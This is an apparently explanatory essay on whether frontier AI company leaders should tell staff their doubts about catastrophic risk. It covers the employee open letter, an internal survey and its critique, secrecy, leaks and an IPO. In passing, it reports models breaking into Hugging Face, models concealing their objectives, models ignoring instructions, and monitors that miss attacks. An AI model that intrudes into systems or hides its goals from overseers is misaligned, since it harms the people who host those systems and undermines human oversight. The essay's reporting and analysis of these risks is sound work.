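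Hubinger's reassurance in September was about current models, but by November employees were talking about unreleased models whose advances had shocked researchers. Hubinger and the employees could therefore both have been right.

Some of these people may be wrong. A company could find out which ones, but it would need better evidence than anyone has published.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
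| Concern rises with seniority (Marks) | Confidential estimates from a random sample of staff, all for the same outcome and period, split by rank and department |
| Leaders voice more fear in private than in the press (Coxon) | A leader's internal talks set beside press interviews from the same month |
| Executives are out of touch (employees in November) | Executives' and researchers' forecasts of an unreleased model's safety results, compared with the actual results |

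The first test is more useful if it also asks employees to guess the chief executive's own estimate. Suppose staff put the risk at 15% on average and guess that the chief executive would say 2%. The company has a communication problem if the chief executive's actual estimate is also 15%. If it is 2%, staff understand their leader's view and disagree with it.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The largest public expression of staff concern is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI developers. It was published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this creates a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore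 need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world control how fast automated AI development advances.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped it spread so quickly. The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,224 a day after publication, according to the AI blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

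Many of the signers were leaders themselves, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders. From OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain signed. So did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Coxon and Hubinger also signed, so six weeks before resigning, Coxon had made the same request as Anthropic's chief executive. Thezvi thought xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

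Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic pointed to its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before. Sam Altman was not among the prominent signers thezvi listed, but he said on a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

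The endorsements made it safer for employees to sign, but managers could learn less from each later signature because the company had already praised what employees were signing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, objected that the letter was too soft. In a commentary that thezvi quoted, Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, yet the letter says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

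Soares also thought the public could take the phrase "address emerging risks" to refer to models that escape from test environments, while the signers could mean machines that replace humanity. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control, but was still glad the statement existed and called it progress.

Thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the drafting, arguing that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop", and that the vagueness about how bad things could get allowed people with quite different views to sign the same text. I think that is right politically, but it makes the letter a poor guide to what any particular signer believes.

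### What the signatures measure

Seventy signers left public comments on the first day, and they disagreed in ways the signature total does not show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

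Even people who know many signers give different accounts of what they want. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to a number of signers, as saying "They don't want a pause." Marks wrote in September that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. A slowdown is different from a pause, and opinions may have hardened in the six weeks between the two statements, but Wildeford and Marks may also know different people.

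Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company had signed by the evening of July 28, and thezvi reprinted the figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of staff who signed depends on both how many agreed with the letter and how many of those people got round to signing it, so Anthropic's staff may not be three times as worried as OpenAI's. If 40% of staff agreed at all three companies, the table would mean that about a quarter of those who agreed had signed at Anthropic, a twelfth at OpenAI and a twentieth at Google. Differences that large are plausible on the first day. Colleagues may have passed the letter around more at one company than another, and an Anthropic employee could see that the chief executive had signed.

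The views of people who did not sign are even harder to infer. Some will have disagreed with the text, some will have thought it too weak, as Soares did, and many others were presumably busy or had not seen it.

The figures are rough. Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. The Google row is the least reliable because its employee count seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud.

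The list isn't enough to confirm or refute Marks's claim about seniority either. Overall, 4% of staff at the three companies signed. Thezvi noticed that the rate was far higher among the best-known people, but suspected that the organisers had concentrated on senior staff.

The letter could show employees and leaders that the worry was widespread. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it too, and so on. An executive who had assumed that only the safety team was worried could find a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson from Anthropic on the list. Even with the companies' approval, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list.

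### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Companies can also survey their staff. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, has a section on an "internal model use survey", and later cards have one too. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the company relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees when it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

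The details are public largely because of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

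Eleven people chose that answer and five chose something else. Anthropic then messaged the five directly to ask what they had meant. It reported that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR found this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct its report.

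METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Selective follow-up can distort a result even without pressure. If misreading the question made some people's answers too alarming and others' too reassuring, checking only the alarming answers leaves the overly reassuring ones uncorrected.

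The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought the answer options were a bigger problem. Even if all 16 people had thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

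Sixteen is also a small number. If 17% of the research staff had disagreed with the final result, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Nothing indicates that the 16 were chosen at random.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it based this conclusion on its own tests and months of public use, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It recommended that the survey use a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a box where people could enter any percentage.

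Messaging respondents to ask what they meant by a worrying answer can also distort later surveys, and the company might not notice. Respondents learn which answers lead to a message, and next time they may pick one that doesn't.

Anthropic has surveyed about eight times as many staff on a different subject. For research on how AI was changing its own work, it asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used Claude. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. That is probably harmless in a survey about working habits, but a company that wanted honest estimates of catastrophic risk would do better to leave it out.

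### xAI's possible survey, and the scores for risk culture

xAI's safety framework comes closer to asking about the future itself. It says that the company may survey employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A survey like that could pick up a worry such as Hubinger's, which a question about one model would miss. But the wording leaves xAI free never to hold it. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had swapped "would" for "may" in several of its other commitments when it revised the framework in August 2025.

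The evaluation, by the nonprofit SaferAI, first appeared in December 2025 and scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. On risk culture, eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. xAI scored 50% for the possible survey. Anthropic also scored 50%, for mandatory security training, which may well be valuable but doesn't help leaders find out what staff think. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because it interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk. Interviews are slower than a survey and not anonymous, but an engineer can use one to raise something nobody thought to ask about.

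A separate criterion covered speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can report concerns safely. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no commitment to protect people from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores apply only to documents. A company may protect its staff well under a policy that its safety framework never mentions, or promise protection and fail to provide it. Of the 12, only Anthropic promised not to bind current or former employees to non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Hubinger and Marks both still worked at Anthropic when they posted that AI could wipe out humanity.

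## Why might leaders keep their doubts from staff?

Leaders rarely explain in public why they left something out of a memo, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from interviews, stock market filings and press reports that rely on unnamed insiders. Some of the likely reasons are strong, but each justifies withholding only part of a risk judgment. For instance, a company may need to keep a training method secret without needing to hide how worried its chief executive is.

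### Trade secrets and model security

Some of a frontier developer's most valuable knowledge is simple enough to memorize. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that some of it was like "a one line equation". Anthropic had found design changes that made training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers because they had the same effect as owning more chips. It told people about a given multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few employees could leak all of the secrets, although more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells operate, and guaranteed that a 1,000-person company where everyone knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy.

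Leaders may also restrict information as a safety measure, because they fear a catastrophe. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

In 2025, OpenAI put stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, allegedly trained on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach (City AM, *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*).

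OpenAI began requiring employees to have clearance for each project, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, employees working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection.

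Tents can hide a danger from everyone who might recognise it. Suppose one team finds that a new training method makes a model much better at hacking, and a team in another tent finds that the same model ignores instructions during long tasks. Each problem looks manageable alone. Only someone cleared for both projects can see how bad the combination is, and that person is likely to be a busy executive. OpenAI has not blamed tenting for the lost warning about the agents' message board, but each barrier between teams makes such a failure more likely.

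Security is a good reason to restrict methods, weights and the details of unfixed weaknesses, but a poor reason to restrict a leader's overall view of the danger. Amodei seems to accept something like this distinction. In a 2023 podcast, he described separating out the few things that needed protection and being as open as possible about the rest, according to a Chinese-language article by 茄子 (2026), *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*.

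### Leaks

Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a particular memo to a reporter, and that they decide independently. If the memo goes to 5,567 people, which was Anthropic's size in July 2026 according to LinkedIn, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.999^5,567 ≈ 99.6%

Leaders might keep their doubts from staff because a candid message could leak. If each recipient independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, a figure invented here for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 18% with 200 recipients and 1% with ten. If the real odds are similar, a chief executive can speculate openly about disaster only with a small group.

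Both OpenAI and Anthropic plan for leaks. When OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, it announced the filing itself because it expected the news to get out, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited some of the banks working on its listing to four bankers each, and that one person told Reuters this was probably for fear of leaks. Anthropic also watermarked every copy of its filings and logged which pages the bankers viewed.

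Leaked sentences usually lose their caveats, so a leader who writes three paragraphs of doubt and one alarming number can expect to see only the number in the news. Leaders can prepare for this by writing every company-wide message as though it will become public, and by publishing the whole text if part of it leaks. This will probably make them write more guardedly, which is the habit Jacob Coxon complained about. But a guarded message can still include an estimate, the reasons for doubt and the evidence that would change the estimate. Evan Hubinger's public posts included most of these.

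### Lawsuits

Leaders may keep doubts from staff because internal messages can be used against the company in court. Amodei's 2022 memo became public through court records four years after he wrote it. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant internal documents. Legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, but a chief executive's reflections to the whole company seldom qualify. If a model later contributed to many deaths, the victims' lawyers would want to show a jury that the company had foreseen it. Many states allow punitive damages against a defendant who consciously disregarded a known danger. A cautious company lawyer might well advise leaders to say less about their doubts, and to do so in person rather than in writing.

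Even if leaders keep their doubts from staff, a court can still learn of them from what the leaders have written to one another or by making them testify. A jury might also think worse of executives who recognised a danger and told nobody than of executives who told their staff, invited objections and recorded what they did next.

The legal exposure depends on how specific the doubt is. Amodei has publicly given a figure of 25%, so repeating it at a company meeting adds little. A statement such as "This model could help someone make a bioweapon, and the safeguard isn't ready" would be far more damaging in court. Leaders therefore have the strongest legal reason to withhold the specific warnings that people preparing a release most urgently need to hear.

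### The stock market listing

Anthropic confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on June 1, 2026. A company must file this document before it first sells shares to the public. Palazzolo reported in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and began trading in November, ahead of OpenAI.

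US law restricts how a company can promote its shares before the SEC clears the registration statement, a time lawyers call the quiet period. Until the public filing, the company generally cannot offer shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the stock. After the filing, written offers must use an approved form of prospectus. A company may still publish a bare notice of its plans and ordinary factual news about its business. In its June notice, for example, Anthropic (2026) said that it had not set the number of shares or the price, and that the notice was not an offer.

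The quiet period is a weak reason to withhold a warning from staff that AI might kill everyone, because such a warning is unlikely to help sell shares. An upbeat memo about next year's revenue would be riskier if it leaked.

Inconsistency between what a company tells staff and what it tells investors is a more serious problem. A company is liable for important misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, and the Supreme Court ruled in the 2015 Omnicare case that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company described catastrophe as remote in its prospectus while its chief executive put the odds at one in four in a memo to staff, investors could use the memo in court. The company could avoid this by softening the memo or making the prospectus more candid.

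Anthropic's prospectus is franker than most. In it, the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also tells investors that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The commentary site The State of AI points out that these warnings carry legal liability, unlike Anthropic's earlier ones.

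Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the listing changed how leaders talked more because they wanted to reassure investors than because of any legal ban. Securities law evidently left them a lot of room, since between the draft and the public filing Amodei still published the essay calling for a slowdown, and Hubinger and Samuel Marks posted about human extinction.

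Once a company's shares trade publicly, insider-trading law forbids anyone with important nonpublic information from trading on it or tipping off somebody who might. An unannounced decision to hold back a major model probably counts as such information, but a general fear of AI hardly does, especially if the prospectus already mentions it. The SEC's Regulation FD also forbids a company from giving such information selectively to analysts and investors. Leaders can still brief their own employees in confidence, including those who own shares, because that rule covers disclosure to people outside the company.

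If leaders tell employees that a model is delayed, those employees have to be careful about selling shares. In July, Anthropic considered getting around this by requiring all employees to sell through preset plans, normally used only by top executives and some finance and legal staff, Reuters reported, citing The Information. With such a plan, an employee who had arranged in January to sell 100 shares in April could still sell them after learning in March that a release would be delayed.

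According to 茄子, one person familiar with the discussions said Anthropic wanted information to keep flowing freely among its staff after the listing. The proposed trading plans would take away employees' freedom to choose when to sell their shares, and in July it was unclear whether Anthropic had decided to adopt them. The proposal was unusual, since only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even their directors and top executives to trade solely through such plans. Still, it shows that a listed company can restrict employees' share trading instead of their access to information.

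Securities law leaves employees free to discuss public information and their general opinions about AI, although company policy or a contract may be stricter. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop them from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. OpenAI's draft filing was confidential, so its description of the same risks could not be compared with Anthropic's.

### Competitors and politicians

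Leaders might keep their doubts from staff because a warning that leaks could help a rival. Knowing that something works can be almost as useful as knowing the method. If a leader tells staff that the next model may be able to automate most AI research, and that this is frightening, a competitor who hears about it learns which line of research is working. The competitor may then move people onto it, speeding up the race.

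Candour about risk can also provoke opposition. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A rival that said nothing alarming might avoid these problems and also hire the engineers customers prefer.

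These drawbacks are real, but Anthropic accepted many of them when it needed investors' money. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic even described its core business plan, recursive self-improvement, in its prospectus and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. A company that has published its strategy for potential investors cannot easily argue that competition prevents its leaders from telling employees what worries them about that strategy.

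### Mistaking a guess for a measurement

An executive might be willing to share a doubt but not put a number on it. Once the person in charge says "25%", colleagues may treat the guess as a measurement, repeat it in meetings and adjust their own estimates towards it.

Amodei's figures show how quickly the details get lost. The 2022 memo and the 2025 interview described the bad outcome in different words, and by October 2026 Nolan was reporting a third version, a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Someone who read only one of these would not know the others existed.

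Leaving the number out also creates problems, because people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they disagree about the odds. In 1951, American intelligence officials agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

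A leader can reduce both kinds of confusion by calling the number a guess and describing the possibilities behind it, which also gives engineers something to dispute. Asking staff to write down their own estimates first would limit the leader's influence on them.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued against secret AGI development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build still more powerful systems, and thought only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams would know.

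In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously and which fixes were too expensive. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that this group believed was aligned, partly because they would want to believe they had not been taking huge risks.

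Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would keep model weights secure but publish what their best internal systems could do, along with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking the company to vet their posts. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, although the same small group would still make the decisions.

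The benefit of extra reviewers depends on how differently they think. If each has a 10% chance of spotting a fatal error and they work independently, at least one of ten will spot it about 65% of the time. If all ten trained together and share the assumption that contains the error, the chance may stay close to 10%. This is a reason to include reviewers from outside the safety team and outside the company.

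Kokotajlo once believed that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn of the progress through spying. Amodei's 2023 remarks are probably the clearest defence of compartmentalization by the head of a frontier developer, but they predate Kokotajlo's argument and mostly concern training methods and weights, which Kokotajlo would also protect.

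A defender of secrecy could argue that silence might still slow down domestic rivals, because they are much worse at spying on American companies than a foreign intelligence service is. A few months' delay would justify the silence if it made the race safer, but not if the leading company used the time to take risks that nobody else could see. The argument also gives leaders a reason not to tell staff, because a secret shared with 5,000 employees probably won't last long.

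Employees also have a claim to know about their leaders' doubts, whether or not they would catch any errors. An engineer who thinks the risk is 1%, working for a chief executive who thinks it is 25%, has agreed to a much smaller risk than the chief executive believes the company is taking. The engineer might carry on after hearing the higher figure, but would then be making an informed choice.

Kokotajlo's worry about motivated executives applies especially after a company goes public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and Anthropic must legally balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. Employees get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as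 letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, employees have a small formal role in governing the company, and they need to know its leaders' doubts to use it well.

Employees are not neutral judges, because many became millionaires when the company went public, and a delay that makes everyone safer could cost them money. Telling them about doubts makes it harder for executives to deceive themselves, but people with nothing to gain from the share price would be a better check.

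### What the physicists at Los Alamos knew

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on the rule that people should know only what their jobs required. Tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked the meetings but let them continue.

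In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the physics research, and theorists at Los Alamos later worked on it. Shortly before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A circle of physicists and a few of their superiors knew about the concern, but the public and nearly all of the project's workers did not.

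That small circle got the answer right, which is some evidence for secrecy. But the physicists could check the danger with equations they largely trusted. AI Futures Project argued that the people deciding whether an advanced AI is safe will rely less on calculation and more on speculation. When the evidence is worse, a few experts are more likely to miss something, so the case for telling more people is stronger. The Army's secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union, the opponent that mattered most in the long run, whose spies learned about the bomb while most of Congress knew nothing.

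### Sharing the danger without the recipe

Most doubts can be separated from the technical secrets behind them, although some need editing first.

| What a leader might tell staff | What a rival or attacker could learn | Who could hear it |
|---|---|---|
| There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that our safety methods stop working | Very little | Everyone |
| If the next model fails its monitoring tests, we will delay it | That a model is coming and might be late | Everyone, with care over share sales |
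| A recent training change has made our models harder to monitor | That the change exists, and perhaps where to look for it | Everyone, if the message leaves out the method |
| Our monitor misses this particular kind of attack | A way past the safeguard | The people fixing it, until they have finished |

OpenAI made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it described its tests of Astra's hacking ability and the results without publishing instructions for training the model. It could have given employees an early version of that account in August, when it first became suspicious, as long as it left out the unfixed software flaws.

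Leaders cannot always share a risk judgment while keeping technical secrets, because sometimes the judgment itself explains how to build the technology. Years before he ran Anthropic's security policy, Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that AI would keep improving as developers added computing power and data. The argument was both a reason to worry about how fast powerful AI might arrive and advice on how to build it. Amodei showed the document to only a few people, inspired partly by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. By 2023, Amodei thought nobody would learn anything new from it, but he still had not published it.

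Secrets like that stop mattering once rivals work out the method, so a company could set a review date for each restriction and release the judgment when that has happened. Until then, employees who receive an edited version need a way to know that the editing was fair. At least 200 people at Anthropic can already read its Risk Reports in full. They could tell their colleagues whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion, without revealing what it is.

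## Does hearing about an uncertain danger harm morale and trust?

Leaders may also withhold their doubts because they expect a frank warning to frighten staff and damage trust in the company. Nobody appears to have tested this at a frontier developer by measuring how employees felt before and after an executive talked to them about catastrophic risk. The direct evidence consists of press interviews, posts on X and one small survey of a broader group. Some people who work on AI are almost certainly distressed, but this evidence can't separate the effect of what leaders say from the effects of long hours, alarming test results and the news.

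### Distress among people who work on AI

The most specific report concerns a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' most advanced models. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several of the institute's staff had taken leave or received counselling because of mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the situation pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to the technology, which was spreading and improving faster than expected. Hiring more testers would ease the strain of the testing but not the strain caused by the technology's progress and spread.

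These testers learn about dangerous abilities by measuring them, and a company's own safety researchers do much the same work. An executive who kept quiet to spare those researchers worry would often be hiding something the researchers had already seen.

The evidence from inside the companies is mostly statements by individuals. In February 2026, Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", as quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The word "finally" suggests that Pham knew the argument for some time before finding it frightening. If that is common, an executive's risk percentages may affect employees' mood less than watching the models improve does. After resigning, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that AI staff were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic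 researcher says* (2026). Coxon also argued for a slowdown in that interview, and so had a reason to stress the fear.

The title of Marcus (2026), *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, is a dramatic description of the employees who complained to Axios in November. Whether or not they were panicking, they distrusted executives who seemed too calm. Hearing a leader admit to serious worry might have increased trust, at least among these employees.

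The best available percentages come from *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on a 2026 survey of 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Burnout affected 59% of respondents, guilt 56%, anxiety or worry 54% and fear of death 22%, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most kept functioning but struggled to rest and stay motivated. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and even a random sample of 80 would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the 45%. It is also unclear how many worked at an AI company.

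Readers of the post disagreed about the cause of the distress. One pointed out that 51% of postdocs in a Nature survey had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, so ordinary pressures such as long hours and competition for status might explain much of it. Another replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar rates of distress suggest an extra burden from thinking about catastrophe. A further reply was that much of the field lives on fellowships lasting a few months, each followed by another application. Short fellowships would not explain distress well at a frontier developer, where many employees have become rich, but long hours still might.

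In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues discuss a more immediate strain on people who act as malicious users to test whether a model will produce harmful content. These testers would face that strain even if AI posed no catastrophic risk.

### Two plants and a merger

Schweiger and DeNisi (1991) tested this question in an experiment on a more ordinary threat, a merger. They studied two plants of a company that had just announced one, and collected data four times. Employees in one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a program of frank communication that included a newsletter, a telephone hotline and meetings, while employees in the other received limited information.

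The preview reduced the harm the merger did to employees' attitudes and wellbeing, and the benefit lasted until the study ended. Some measures returned to about where they had been before the announcement. *Benefits of internal communication* (Kippenberger, 1998) describes what seems to be the same merger, between two large light manufacturers that planned to cut redundant staff and close facilities in some divisions. So the employees had good reason to worry, and franker communication still helped.

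The experiment's weakness is that each condition had only one plant, so it compared just two workplaces, however many workers filled in the questionnaires. Data from before the announcement can show whether one plant was happier to begin with, but not whether, say, its manager handled the following months better. If the preview had no effect and the plants diverged for local reasons, the preview plant would still have had the better results half the time.

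Employees at both plants already knew about the merger, so the experiment compared two ways of treating them afterward and did not test whether telling them was better than never telling them. Employees of frontier developers are in a similar position, because they can read Amodei's 25% estimate whether or not he mentions it at work.

Studies that followed employees through other mergers had similar findings. Rafferty and Restubog, in *The Impact of Change Process and Context on Change Reactions and Turnover*, found that employees who attended formal information sessions more often were less anxious, and that those who rated the information highly were less anxious and more committed to the change. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed pilots three times while another airline was taking over theirs, and found that communication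 helped reduce their uncertainty. The number of pilots responding fell from 140 to 104, and the most disaffected may have been the ones who dropped out. Neither study randomly assigned employees to receive information, so perhaps calm employees attend more sessions and rate the information more highly.

Hospital staff reacted strongly to promises. *Impact of hospital mergers on staff job satisfaction* tracked satisfaction from three years before regulators approved a merger until after it was complete. Satisfaction rose while managers were consulting staff about the benefits, fell while the regulator was deciding, and rose again on approval. It then dropped when the promised improvements in services and career prospects failed to appear. A leader who tells AI researchers that the company will take as long as it needs to be safe is making a similar promise, and the researchers will see whether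 the company keeps it when the next release date approaches.

### Warning people about the job itself

A realistic job preview tells applicants or new employees about a job's bad points as well as its good ones. Researchers have tested it far more than the merger preview, and much of this testing was in field experiments that randomly assigned people to see a preview or not. *Realistic Job Previews*, from QIC-WD, an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce, summarises four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The latest is by Earnest, Allen and Landis (2011).

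Realistic job previews have a very modest effect on whether people stay. They make an employer look less attractive but more honest. Phillips's earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies, *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998), linked previews to lower turnover, somewhat better performance and, perhaps surprisingly, fewer applicants dropping out during recruitment.

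A very modest effect is hard to detect in any one company. Suppose a developer hires 500 people and gives half of them a preview that cuts first-year departures from 20% to 18%. It should expect about 45 departures among those who got the preview and 50 among those who didn't. Chance alone often produces a gap that size. A chief executive who tried candour and saw no change in resignations would therefore have learned very little about whether candour affects them.

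Early reviews suggested that previews reduce disappointment with the job by lowering expectations. Earnest and colleagues found more support for a different explanation, that employees take the warning as a sign that the organisation is honest and therefore cares about them. Previews given shortly after hiring also reduce turnover slightly more than previews given before it, which fits the honesty explanation. Lowering expectations would do nothing for an employee who has been at Anthropic for five years and already knows what the job is like, but a warning could still show them that the company is honest.

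Previews might also change who joins. An AI company that told applicants its leaders' real estimates of catastrophe could lose the most worried ones and end up with a calmer workforce that was less likely to notice problems. Or it could attract people who wanted to work on those problems. We can't tell which from the meta-analyses, because ordinary previews describe drawbacks like stressful tasks and awkward hours.

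### Leaders who repeat criticism of themselves

Candour from leaders may also affect psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Most advice tells leaders to build it by asking for feedback. Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, compared asking for feedback with sharing it, in which leaders tell their team about criticism they have already received.

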